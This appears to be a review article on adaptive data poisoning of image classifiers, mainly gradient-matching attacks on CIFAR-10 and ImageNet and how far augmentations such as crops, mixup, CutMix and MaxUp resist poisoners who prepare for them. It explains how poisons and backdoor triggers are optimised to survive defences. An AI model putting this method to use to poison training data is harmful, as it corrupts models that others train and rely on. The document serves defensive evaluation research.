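# Adaptive data poisoning against data augmentation defences

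## Data poisoning, data augmentation and adaptive attacks

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Data augmentation is a routine part of training in which the trainer randomly changes each example every time it is used, for instance by shifting a photograph a few pixels, mirroring it or blending it with another. Trainers adopted augmentation because it makes models more accurate, and researchers later found that it also disrupts many poisoning attacks. When the attacker knows or guesses which changes the trainer will make, some of this protection usually remains, but less than tests against an unprepared attacker suggest. The amount depends on the augmentation, the attacker's goal and how hard the testers tried to beat the defence.

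### What a poisoner wants

In targeted poisoning, the poisoner wants the trained model to misclassify one chosen example but does not alter that example. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl et al., 2020) describes a security system that classifies pictures of luggage, and a person who wants one particular bag to pass as safe. The system classifies all other luggage normally, so routine testing does not reveal the attack.

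A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, a door lock that uses face recognition might open for staff, but also for any stranger wearing a certain pair of sunglasses. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, according to NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The poisoner needs access to the training data and, later, to the input that carries the trigger.

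Other poisoners want to lower a model's overall accuracy. A spammer can pad junk mail with words from ordinary correspondence, so that a filter trained on it starts to block legitimate mail. Some people use poisoning for protection, altering their own photographs so that a model trained on them does badly on clean images. Researchers call these altered photographs unlearnable examples.

A poisoner who controls the labels can easily cause a targeted error by adding the target to the training set with the wrong label. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such label changes from clean-label poisoning, in which the poisoner alters only the inputs and every label stays correct. Clean-label poisoning suits situations where someone else labels the data. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software labels it.

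Two numbers limit what the poisoner may do. The poison budget is the share of the training set that the poisoner may alter, and the perturbation bound is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255. Geiping and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million training photographs, with a bound of 8. That is about 1,300 images, in which no pixel changes by more than about 3% of its range. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) allowed a budget of 1% and a bound of 16 on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes. For a backdoor patch, the limit is usually on the number of pixels instead. A 4×4 patch covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image but can change them completely. Success rates measured under different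 limits aren't directly comparable.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, illustrate targeted poisoning with a photograph of a parrot that the poisoner wants the model to classify as a dog. In symbols, the poisoner's problem is

$$\min_{\Delta \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(F(x^t, \theta(\Delta)),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\Delta) = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_1 + \Delta_1, \theta),\, y_1\big) + \dots + \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_N + \Delta_N, \theta),\, y_N\big)}{N}.$$

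The right-hand part describes the trainer's problem. There are $N$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, and $\Delta_i$ is the poisoner's change to image $i$, which is zero for every image outside the budget. $F(x,\theta)$ is the output of the model with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when that output matches the label. The trainer, who does not know about the parrot, picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the altered images. These weights are written $\theta(\Delta)$ because they depend on the poisoner's changes. The left-hand part describes the poisoner's problem, which is to search the set $\mathcal{C}$ of allowed changes for those that make the trained model give the parrot $x^t$ the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$, "dog".

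Only the left-hand part of the formula differs for the other two goals, as *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) shows. For a backdoor, the poisoner minimises the average loss on images that carry the trigger, using the label the poisoner wants. For a general loss of accuracy, the poisoner maximises the average loss on clean images with their true labels. Simple backdoors skip the optimisation. The poisoner pastes the same patch onto many images of one class, and the model learns to associate the patch with that class during training.

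With augmentation, the trainer minimises the average of $\mathcal{L}(F(a(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),y_i)$ over random transformations $a$ (some methods change the label as well). A poisoner who leaves out $a$ optimises the perturbations $\Delta_i$ for a slightly different training objective from the one the trainer uses. An adaptive attack is built with knowledge of the defence it must survive, so it includes $a$ when optimising the perturbations.

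Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network. To improve $\Delta$, the poisoner has to work out how a small change to a pixel alters the weights at the end of training. For simpler models, such as support vector machines, earlier researchers replaced the whole training process with the mathematical conditions that its solution must satisfy, as Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues explain in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017). That calculation is too heavy for neural networks. The alternative is to differentiate through every step of training, and Huang and colleagues put the number of steps in their setting at around 100,000. Even then, the answer would hold for only one training run, because the starting weights and the order of the images are random and the poisoner sees neither. Two-level problems are also NP-hard, meaning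 that no efficient general method is known. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) cites a 1991 result that this is true even when the upper objective is linear and the lower one quadratic.

Poisoners therefore use approximations. Huang and colleagues looked only two training steps ahead and averaged over 24 partly trained surrogate models, which are the poisoner's own stand-ins for the trainer's unknown model. Making 500 poisons for CIFAR-10 took them about six hours on a graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimated that this method needs the equivalent of nearly 9,000 passes through the training set, which is too many for ImageNet. They instead used gradient matching, which takes less computation and makes poisons whose training gradient points the same way as the gradient that would cause the intended error.

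A poison success rate is the share of trials in which the poisoned model makes the error the poisoner wanted. When a defence is tested, this rate measures only how well one approximate attack method works against it. A better method could do more damage under the same limits.

### The augmentations

Random crops and flips are the standard augmentations. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes the usual procedure for CIFAR-10, in which the trainer adds 4 blank pixels to each side of the image, cuts a random 32×32 window from the 40×40 result, and mirrors it half the time. With 9 × 9 window positions and 2 orientations, each image has only 162 versions. Strong augmentation means anything beyond this, and four methods come up repeatedly.

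Mixup blends two training examples, labels included. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define it as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

where the weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha = 1$ all weights are equally likely, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero nearly every draw leaves one image almost untouched. Take $\lambda = 0.7$ with a dog as the first image and a cat as the second. Writing labels as (dog, cat), the new label is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3). A pixel with value 200 in the dog picture and 100 in the cat picture becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. If the poisoner had raised the dog's pixel by 8, only 5.6 of that would survive.

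The two-way version extends to $k$ images:

$$\tilde{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i x_i, \qquad \tilde{y} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i y_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i = 1.$$

Borgnia and colleagues drew the weights at random in their 2020 paper. The longer follow-up, *DP-InstaHide* (Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues, 2021), sets every weight to $1/k$ for its mathematical analysis. With four equally weighted images, a change of 8 in one of them shrinks to 2.

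Cutout blanks out a square at a random place in an image and keeps the label. On CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor used a 16×16 square, which covers a quarter of the image when it fits inside. They let the square extend past the image's edge and found this critical to good accuracy, probably because the model then sees some images that are mostly whole.

CutMix fills the hole with a piece of another image. In the notation of Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*,

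$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M)\odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)y_B,$$

where $M$ is a grid of ones with a rectangle of zeros, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so its area is a share $1-\lambda$ of the whole. With $\lambda = 0.75$ on a 32×32 picture of a dog, each side is 32 × √0.25 = 16 pixels. The cat patch then covers 256 of 1,024 pixels, and the label is 0.75 dog and 0.25 cat. Unlike mixup, CutMix leaves each surviving pixel at full strength.

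MaxUp is a way of using other augmentations. The trainer makes $m$ random copies $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ of each image and trains only on the copy with the highest loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{1\le i\le m}\mathcal{L}(x'_i,\theta)\Big].$$

Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, used four copies on ImageNet. (*DP-InstaHide* describes the method as keeping the copy with the lowest loss, which looks like a slip, since its own description of the experiments has the worst case.)

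### Why augmentation might weaken a poison

The simplest explanation is that augmentation damages the pattern the poisoner added. A CutMix rectangle can cut a backdoor patch in two or cover it. Borgnia and colleagues put a patch on every CIFAR-10 training image of one class and found that CutMix lowered the poison success rate from 100% to 36%, while mixup left it at 100%. This result fits the explanation, because mixup makes the patch fainter but never removes it, so the model can still learn to associate the patch with the class.

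Mixup may also work by diluting the poisons. If 1% of the training images are poisoned, a poisoned image has a 99% chance of being mixed with a clean one in two-way mixup, and about a 97% chance of being mixed with three clean ones in four-way mixup. The model therefore trains on a weakened version of each poison, with a label that comes partly from other images. This should help less when poisons are common, such as when the poisoner has altered a whole class or most of the dataset.

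The remaining explanation concerns the model. A targeted poison works by bending the decision boundary, the border between what the model calls one class and what it calls another, around a single image. Borgnia and colleagues compare this to gerrymandering. Mixup pushes the model towards changing its answer gradually between examples, which leaves less room for a small pocket of "dog" among the parrots. For MaxUp there is a theorem. Gong and colleagues showed that if the random copies differ by Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$, the expected loss is approximately

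$$\mathcal{L}(x,\theta) + c\,\lVert\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,\theta)\rVert_2,$$

with $c$ growing in proportion to $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. The extra term penalises any model whose loss changes steeply when the input changes a little. Ordinary augmentation, which averages over the copies, lacks this term because the first-order effects cancel. The theorem covers small Gaussian noise, though, and a blanked-out square is neither small nor Gaussian, so for MaxUp with cutout it is suggestive at best.

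Experiments with random labels provide some indirect evidence that mixup may help against poisoning. When Zhang and colleagues replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, the final test error was 44.6% with ordinary training and 12.7% with strong mixup. The model trained with mixup had memorised fewer of the wrong labels. However, these experiments did not test errors chosen deliberately by a poisoner.

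The explanations imply different things about how a poisoner could adapt. If augmentation works mainly by damaging the pattern, a poisoner can spread the pattern out so that any surviving piece is enough. If it works by dilution, a poisoner can look for changes that are still effective at half or a quarter of their strength. Smoothing looks harder to overcome, since it would leave fewer irregular regions for any poison to exploit.

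### Testing against a poisoner who knows

The case for adaptive testing predates most of this work. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied filters that remove odd-looking examples before training. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so testing only those attacks would have made the filters seem safe. They then designed poisons to evade the filters, for instance by placing poisoned examples close together so that none looked isolated. These attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% with 3% poisoned data.

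The same thing happened repeatedly with attacks that alter inputs after training. NIST cites one group that circumvented 13 published defences with attacks designed for each. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) reports that researchers had applied the principle less rigorously to poisoning.

Adaptive tests can also be misleading. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* reports that building its own defence into the surrogate model weakened the attack, because the defence made the poisons harder to optimise. A low success rate in such a test may mean that the defence is strong, or only that the search for poisons went badly.

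It also matters what exactly the poisoner knows, and for augmentation three levels are worth keeping apart:

- **The exact augmentation.** The poisoner knows the method and its settings, and can train a surrogate in the same way. The random draws stay hidden even so: nobody can tell in advance where a CutMix rectangle will fall.
- **The general family.** The poisoner expects, say, some mixture of crops and flips, and prepares for that. Geiping and colleagues assumed no knowledge of the trainer's augmentation, yet applied random shifts, crops and flips while making their poisons. It was a safe guess, given how standard these are.
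- **Nothing.** The poisoner prepares for ordinary training, and the trainer then uses something else.

At the top level, how well the hidden draws protect the trainer depends on whether some change to the image works under most draws and whether the poisoner can find it by sampling. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (2022), which proposes adding random noise to training images, argues that the draws protect a great deal, because noise that can take two values at each of $p$ pixels has $2^p$ patterns, far too many to prepare for. But a poisoner doesn't have to prepare for every pattern. Geiping and colleagues drew one random crop for each poisoned image at every step and relied on the average, without going through all the possible crops, and a poisoner can sample noise in the same way.

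The usual security labels do not correspond exactly to these levels. NIST classes adaptive attacks as "white-box", meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its data and architecture. Geiping and colleagues call their setting "gray-box" because the poisoner knows the model's architecture. But a poisoner can know the architecture without knowing the augmentation, or the reverse, so interpreting a reported success rate requires knowing which transformations were used to make the poisons.

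## Random crops and flips against gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping et al., September 2020) is still the clearest demonstration that a poisoner can make poisons survive augmentation. The trainer in its experiments uses only random crops and flips. Geiping and colleagues measured success both before and after the poisoner prepares for these augmentations, so their results show how much of the protection depended on the poisoner being unprepared.

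### Matching gradients

A neural network learns by gradient descent. At each step the trainer computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the opposite way. If the target image were in the training set with the wrong label, its gradient would pull the weights towards the error. A clean-label poisoner cannot put it there, but can alter $P$ other images so that their average gradient resembles the target's. Call the mislabelled target's gradient $g_t$, and let $h_i$ be the gradient from altered image $i$ with its correct label. The poisoner wants

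$$g_t \approx \frac{h_1+\dots+h_P}{P}.$$

If this held at all the weights the trainer passes through, training on the poisons would have the same effect as training on the mislabelled target. It can't hold exactly, because the size of gradients changes greatly during training. Geiping and colleagues therefore matched only the direction. Write $g_p$ for the sum $h_1+\dots+h_P$. The cosine of the angle between $g_t$ and $g_p$ is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and the poisoner minimises one minus that cosine:

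$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta) = 1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}.$$

This produces the error because of how a training step affects the loss on the mislabelled target. If the trainer takes a step of size $\alpha$ against a gradient $g$, that loss changes by about $-\alpha\langle g_t, g\rangle$, so it falls whenever $g_t$ and $g$ are less than 90° apart. For example, if a network has two weights, with $g_t = (4, 3)$ and $g_p = (0.5, 0)$, the cosine is 2 / (5 × 0.5) = 0.8 and $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.2. A step of size 0.1 on the poisons changes the weights by (−0.05, 0) and the loss on the mislabelled target by about −0.05 × 4 = −0.2. This makes the wrong answer more likely, even though the trainer has never used the target image.

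Geiping and colleagues also proved that training approaches a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss on the mislabelled target, provided that the steps are short enough and the angle between the target gradient and the trainer's whole gradient eventually stays below 90° by a fixed margin. This does not guarantee misclassification, because the loss at such a point could still be high. The angle condition also depends on the clean images, which the poisoner does not control and which usually make up at least 99% of the data. When they measured the angles in real training runs, they found that clean data raised the loss on the mislabelled target, and that adding the poisons changed the alignment enough to flip the prediction.

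The poisoner starts with a surrogate model trained on clean data and keeps its weights fixed. The poisoner then alters images from the class that the target should be mistaken for, so a poisoner who wants an otter classified as a Labrador alters photographs of Labradors. The search takes 250 steps, and after each one the poisoner trims any change that exceeds the perturbation bound. The poisoner repeats the search from eight random starting points and keeps the poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$. The attack depends on the alignment carrying over from one surrogate to the trainer's network, which starts from different random weights.

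### Preparing for the crops and flips

The trainer never uses the poisoned images exactly as the poisoner made them. To allow for this, the poisoner draws a random shift, crop and possibly a flip for each poisoned image at every step, resamples the result to the original size, and computes the alignment on that. With $a_i$ for the random transformation of image $i$, the poisoner's problem becomes

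$$\min_{\Delta\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_P}\!\left[1-\frac{\langle g_t,\,g_p(a)\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert\,\lVert g_p(a)\rVert}\right],\qquad g_p(a)=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}\big(F(a_i(x_i+\Delta_i),\theta),\,y_i\big).$$

The same form works for any augmentation that the poisoner can sample and differentiate, with the relevant training loss in place of this one. One draw per step gives a noisy estimate of the average, and the noise largely cancels over 250 steps. The standard CIFAR-10 procedure can produce 162 versions of each image, and 250 random draws would include about 79% of them.

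The poisoner also has to differentiate through the transformation, which means working out which original pixels to change to alter a given pixel of the transformed image. This is easy for a flip, where the top-left pixel of the flipped image comes from the top right of the original. If a shift falls between pixels, each new pixel is a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the original, and the poisoner divides the correction among those neighbours in the same proportions. Pixels that the crop removes receive no correction at that step.

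A toy example shows what kind of poison this favours. Suppose the trainer shifts a row of four pixels one pixel to the right half the time, with the last pixel wrapping around to the start. If a poisoner adds the alternating pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1), a shift turns it into (−1, +1, −1, +1), and the two average to zero at every pixel. The constant pattern (+1, +1, +1, +1) is the same after a shift and keeps its full strength. The pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) becomes (−1, +1, +1, −1) and keeps part of its strength, with an average of (0, +1, 0, −1). All three patterns change each pixel by the same amount, so they are equally large under the perturbation bound. If the model's response were a weighted sum of the pixels, the alternating pattern would have no effect on average, and a poisoner who minimised the expected loss would move away from it. Real networks can recognise some patterns after a shift,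 so the cancellation is rarely this complete.

The method also works against randomness in other parts of training. In differentially private training, the trainer adds random noise to the gradients to limit the influence of any single example. Geiping and colleagues found that pushing the poison success rate below 15% this way reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points. Even then, a poisoner who knew the noise level could counter the defence effectively just by adding freshly drawn noise to the poison gradient at every step.

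### The CIFAR-10 comparison

To measure the effect of the adaptation, Geiping and colleagues let the poisoner alter 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, with a perturbation bound of 16. They drew ten random cases, each with its own target and wrong label. For each case they made one set of poisons and trained eight new copies of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, so each figure below comes from 80 trained networks. A trial succeeded only if the network gave the target the exact label the poisoner wanted.

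| Surrogate models | Poisoner augments | Trainer augments | Success rate (standard error) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no | no | 100.00% (0.00) |
| 1 | no | yes | 32.50% (12.27) |
| 1 | yes | yes | 91.25% (6.14) |
| 8 | no | no (as printed) | 78.75% (11.77) |

Crops and flips cut an unprepared poisoner's success rate by about two thirds, but a poisoner who prepared for them regained most of it. The standard errors are large because they reflect differences between only ten targets. Even so, the gap between 32.5% and 91.25% is about four standard errors if the rows are treated as independent, so it is unlikely to be chance. Two other experiments, apparently with the same setting, gave 90%. The gap between 91.25% and 100% is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it is unclear from this experiment whether crops and flips still give any protection against a prepared poisoner.

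Crops and flips probably stopped the unprepared poisoner almost completely for some targets and hardly at all for others. The standard error of 12.27 points over ten targets implies that their success rates had a standard deviation of about 39 points. If every target had been equally vulnerable, testing eight networks per target would have produced a standard deviation of only about 17 points.

As printed, neither side augments in the row with eight surrogate models, yet the success rate is lower than the 100% that a single surrogate reached under the same conditions. The most likely explanation is a misprint in the "trainer augments" column. The caption presents augmentation as a way to make poisons as strong as those from an eight-model ensemble with less computation, and that comparison makes sense only if the trainer also augmented in the ensemble test. If so, eight surrogates raised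 the success rate from 32.5% to 78.75% without any preparation for crops and flips, perhaps because poisons that work on many models depend less on exact pixel positions. The difference between 78.75% and 91.25% is within the noise.

The result also depends on how the poisoner optimises the poisons. With 50 optimisation steps instead of 250, the augmenting poisoner's success rate fell from 91.25% to 40%. The rate was 61.25% when the poisoner tried to match the size of the gradients as well as their direction. A tester who stopped after 50 steps could have concluded that crops and flips defeat most poisons, including adapted ones.

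The table has no row in which only the poisoner augments, so it doesn't show whether preparing for augmentation weakens poisons when the trainer doesn't use it.

### ImageNet and an unknown trainer

On ImageNet, the trainer also used random crops and flips, but Geiping and colleagues reported no comparison without them. With a budget of 0.05%, or about 640 images, and a bound of 8, their attack succeeded against ResNet-18 in eight of ten cases (80%), with only one network trained per case. In a separate ImageNet test, they randomly discarded part of the training data, poisons included. All five attempts still succeeded when they discarded half of the data, and three of five succeeded when they discarded 70%.

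They also tried Cloud AutoML, a Google service that trained a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the model. The poisoner had to guess the architecture and presumably the augmentation. The attack used ResNet-18 as the surrogate, a budget of 0.1% and a larger bound of 32. In five training runs on one target, the wrong label was always among the model's top five predictions but came first only once, a success rate of 20% by the measure used in the other experiments. One target is too few for a reliable estimate, and the test cannot separate the effect of an unknown augmentation from that of an unknown model.

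Making the poisons for ImageNet took less than four hours on one graphics processor. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison, the earlier method that looks two training steps ahead, would have needed more than 500 days. Gradient matching is faster because the poisoner can download one pretrained model and work only with the images they alter. Preparing for crops and flips adds little computation, since the poisoner has to pass every poisoned image through the network anyway. Using eight surrogates means training eight models and computing a gradient for each.

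### Older attacks under standard training

The older attacks did much worse when trainers used ordinary methods. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) recreated four of them in roughly their original settings, then changed one part of the set-up at a time. Feature collision alters images so that the network's internal representation of them is close to that of the target. Convex polytope surrounds the target's representation with those of several poisons. The other two attacks are backdoors. The middle column below shows the results after adding augmentation, normalisation (rescaling the pixel values) and stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimiser, wherever the original set-up lacked them. The last column shows results from the paper's standard benchmark, in which the trainer starts from random weights and uses augmentation, with a budget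 of 1% and a bound of 8.

| Attack | Original setting | With ordinary training methods | Benchmark, range over three architectures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 0–3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 0–1% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 0–2% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 0–4% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 8–45% |

(The main text of the benchmark paper gives 19.09% for convex polytope in the middle column, while its appendix has 12%.)

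The middle column doesn't isolate the effect of augmentation on poisons, because some attacks gained normalisation or a new optimiser at the same time. The hidden-trigger backdoor is the cleanest case, since its original set-up already had both, and its success rate still fell from 69% to 11%. But Schwarzschild and colleagues describe adding the augmentation when pre-training the model, before it was exposed to any poisons. The drop therefore seems to come from a change in the model, which also became more accurate, rather than from damage to the poisons.

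Augmentation is also only part of the reason the older attacks failed in the benchmark. Geiping and colleagues tested feature collision inside their own framework, and it succeeded only 3.75% of the time against ResNet-18, compared with 90% for gradient matching, even though the poisoner prepared for crops and flips. Feature collision relies on the network's internal representations staying nearly fixed while it learns from the poisons. That is a reasonable assumption when a trainer fine-tunes an existing model, but not when the trainer starts from random weights.

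Gradient matching did less well in the benchmark than in the CIFAR-10 comparison. Poisons made with ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18, 25% against MobileNetV2 and 8% against VGG11, the last two of which have different architectures from ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues report 36% for MobileNetV2 on the same benchmark. Halving the perturbation bound from 16 to 8 probably explains much of the drop on ResNet-18, though the benchmark also used other targets and longer training. When Geiping and colleagues made the poisons with two surrogates of each architecture, success against VGG11 rose from 8% to 35%. Making poisons with the wrong architecture can therefore greatly reduce their success, even when the poisoner expects the augmentation.

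Gradient matching did not always have the highest success rate. On TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it succeeded in 32% of trials where the model was trained from random weights, while bullseye polytope, a newer relative of convex polytope, succeeded in 44%. With 25 trials each, the difference could easily be chance, but bullseye polytope's result shows that at least one attack of the older type can work against a trainer who starts from scratch and uses augmentation.

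All the models in the benchmark used augmentation, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 87% to 95%. Few trainers would give up that gain, so the 100% success rate against a trainer who doesn't augment has little practical relevance. It is more useful to compare poisoners who prepare for augmentation with those who don't, when the trainer uses it.

### Retests from 2025 and 2026

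Gradient matching also worked in a much larger test, but its success varied widely with the target. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, took 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10 and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. With eight trained networks per attack and a poisoning budget of 1%, the average success rate across the 900 attacks was 78.94%. About 59% of the attacks succeeded every time, while 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time.

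Xu and colleagues could partly predict which targets would be hard to poison. They trained 100 clean models and recorded how often each image was classified correctly throughout training. Among planes, the poisoning success rate was 47% for the 50 images classified correctly most often and 94% for the 50 classified correctly least often. Some of the successes in the second group did not require the poison, because the clean model already gave the label that the poisoner wanted. The gap was much wider in a test with another network, VGG-13. For one of the wrong labels they tried, poisoning succeeded 9% of the time on the images classified correctly most often and 100% of the time on those classified correctly least often.

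This makes averages over ten targets, like those in the 2020 comparison, look unreliable. A few more easy or hard targets would have changed every figure, though the comparison between rows is safer because Geiping and colleagues used the same cases throughout. Xu and colleagues did not compare training with and without augmentation. It would be useful to know whether crops and flips mainly protect the targets that are already hard to poison, as the wide spread in the 2020 results might suggest.

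Researchers still use gradient matching as a standard test. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used it as one of seven attacks to test a method for removing poisons before training. The trainer has an expert verify a small number of images as clean or poisoned, then discards training images that resemble the known poisons. In every test of targeted poisoning on CIFAR-10, the method found at least 480 of the 500 poisons and kept the attack's success rate at or below 5%. Geiping and colleagues had found that a filter for unusual images did only slightly better than random guessing. A poison that works despite augmentation can still be easy to find if the trainer already has confirmed examples of it.

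Of the newer experiments, *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026) comes closest to repeating the comparison of trainers with and without augmentation. In its tests on CIFAR images, augmentation significantly helped the trainer. Without augmentation, the poison showed up in the same location each time. These results agree with the toy example, but the poisoner had not adapted.

Crops and flips are also a fairly easy case for the poisoner. They keep most of the image at its original intensity, don't change the label and don't mix in a second image. Borgnia and colleagues tested the same gradient-matching attack against Mixup and CutMix, which both combine two images.

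## Mixup, CutMix, cutout and MaxUp against an adapted attack

In November 2020, two months after gradient matching appeared, Borgnia and colleagues published the most direct test of strong augmentation against a poisoner who prepares for it. Three of them had helped develop gradient matching. They found that four-way mixup and MaxUp stopped nearly every poison when the poisoner expected only crops and flips. When the poisoner prepared for the augmentation, four-way mixup lost more than half of its effect, while MaxUp remained mostly effective. The other augmentations protected less, but it is hard to say how much less because each figure comes from about 20 trials.

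### The experiment

Borgnia and colleagues used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with a budget of 1% and a perturbation bound of 16, as Geiping and colleagues had when testing crops and flips. Every trainer in the new tests used crops and flips, and most added one strong augmentation or another defence. In each of 20 runs, Borgnia and colleagues drew a random target and a random wrong label, made a set of poisons, trained a new network on the poisoned data and checked how it classified the target.

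In the unadapted attack, the poisoner expected the trainer to use only crops and flips, while in the adapted attack the poisoner knew which other augmentations the trainer would use.

| Trainer's method | Unadapted attack | Adapted attack | Accuracy on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crops and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.08% |
| Mixup | 45% | 72% | 91.50% |
| Four-way mixup | 5% | 55% | 87.45% |
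| Cutout | 60% | 81.25% | 91.64% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.62% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.05% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.33% |
| DP-SGD, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.62% |

For MaxUp, the trainer drew four random cutouts of each image. DP-SGD is the usual form of differentially private training, a defence that adds noise to the gradients.

### How the poisoner adapted

Training with mixup gives a network different weights, so poisons made on a surrogate trained without mixup may not work on it. The adapted poisoner therefore trained the surrogate with the same augmentation the trainer used.

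A low success rate for the unadapted attack is weak evidence that an augmentation is a good defence. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* warns that most changes to the training procedure, even a different learning rate or optimiser, would also leave the poisons poorly matched to the victim's training. A different learning rate would give no protection against a poisoner who copied it.

The results for four-way mixup suggest that this effect can be large. Borgnia and colleagues drew the mixing weights at random, and at their settings the heaviest of four images gets 52% of the weight on average, compared with 75% for the heavier of two. A pixel change of 16 therefore shrinks to about 8 even when the poison has the largest weight. But the trainer dilutes the poisons just as much in the adapted test, so dilution alone cannot explain why only 5% of the unadapted attacks succeeded. Strong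 augmentation lowered the success rate by 85 percentage points when the poisoner had the wrong surrogate and by 35 with the right one.

A stronger adapted attack may exist. Borgnia and colleagues describe retraining the surrogate, but they do not say that the poisoner also applied mixup or CutMix while optimising the poisons. Doing this for crops and flips had nearly tripled the success rate in the earlier test. For two-way mixup, the poisoner would draw a partner image $x_{j}$ and a weight $\lambda_i$ for each poison at every step, and compute the poison gradient on the mixture:

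$$g_p=\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_{\theta}\,\mathcal{L}\Big(F\big(\lambda_i(x_i+\Delta_i)+(1-\lambda_i)x_{j},\,\theta\big),\;\lambda_i y_i+(1-\lambda_i)y_{j}\Big).$$

The poisoner would then align the gradient of the augmented poisons with the target's gradient, on average over the random draws. The search would favour perturbations that still work when they are faint and when half the image has been replaced. For MaxUp, the poisoner would generate four cutout versions of each poison and use the gradient from the version with the highest loss.

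Mixup is a little harder to adapt to than crops and flips, because the poisoner needs partner images as well as the images they alter. They probably don't need the trainer's exact data, though. In one ImageNet test by Geiping and colleagues, the attack succeeded in four of five cases even though the poisoner's surrogate model and the trainer's model were trained on different random halves of the data.

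Optimising through the augmentation might not help. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, building the defence into the search weakened the attack, and retraining the surrogate worked best. But that defence creates new poisons throughout training, which is probably much harder to optimise through than a blend of two photographs. The adapted figures are best read as a minimum for what a prepared poisoner could achieve. In their 2021 follow-up, Borgnia and colleagues tested mixup with added noise against what they call an "improved adaptive attack".

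The follow-up also tests ImageNet and two older attacks, but only with an unprepared poisoner. On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded in nine of ten trials without strong augmentation, five of ten with two-way mixup and three of ten with four-way mixup. Mixup and CutMix each cut the success rate of feature collision from 80% to 5%. They reduced that of convex polytope less, from 95% to 70% with mixup and 50% with CutMix. Borgnia and colleagues suggest that feature collision is easier to disrupt because it makes each poison independently, while the poisons in convex polytope surround the target as a group. Given the result for four-way mixup on CIFAR-10, all these reductions could be much smaller against a prepared poisoner.

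### Why CutMix did better against the adapted attack

CutMix is the only defence in the table for which adapting the attack made it less successful. The adapted attack succeeded 60% of the time against CutMix and 72% against mixup. Borgnia and colleagues think CutMix did better because the poisoner cannot know where the trainer will cut. With mixup, the whole perturbation stays in the blended image, only fainter.

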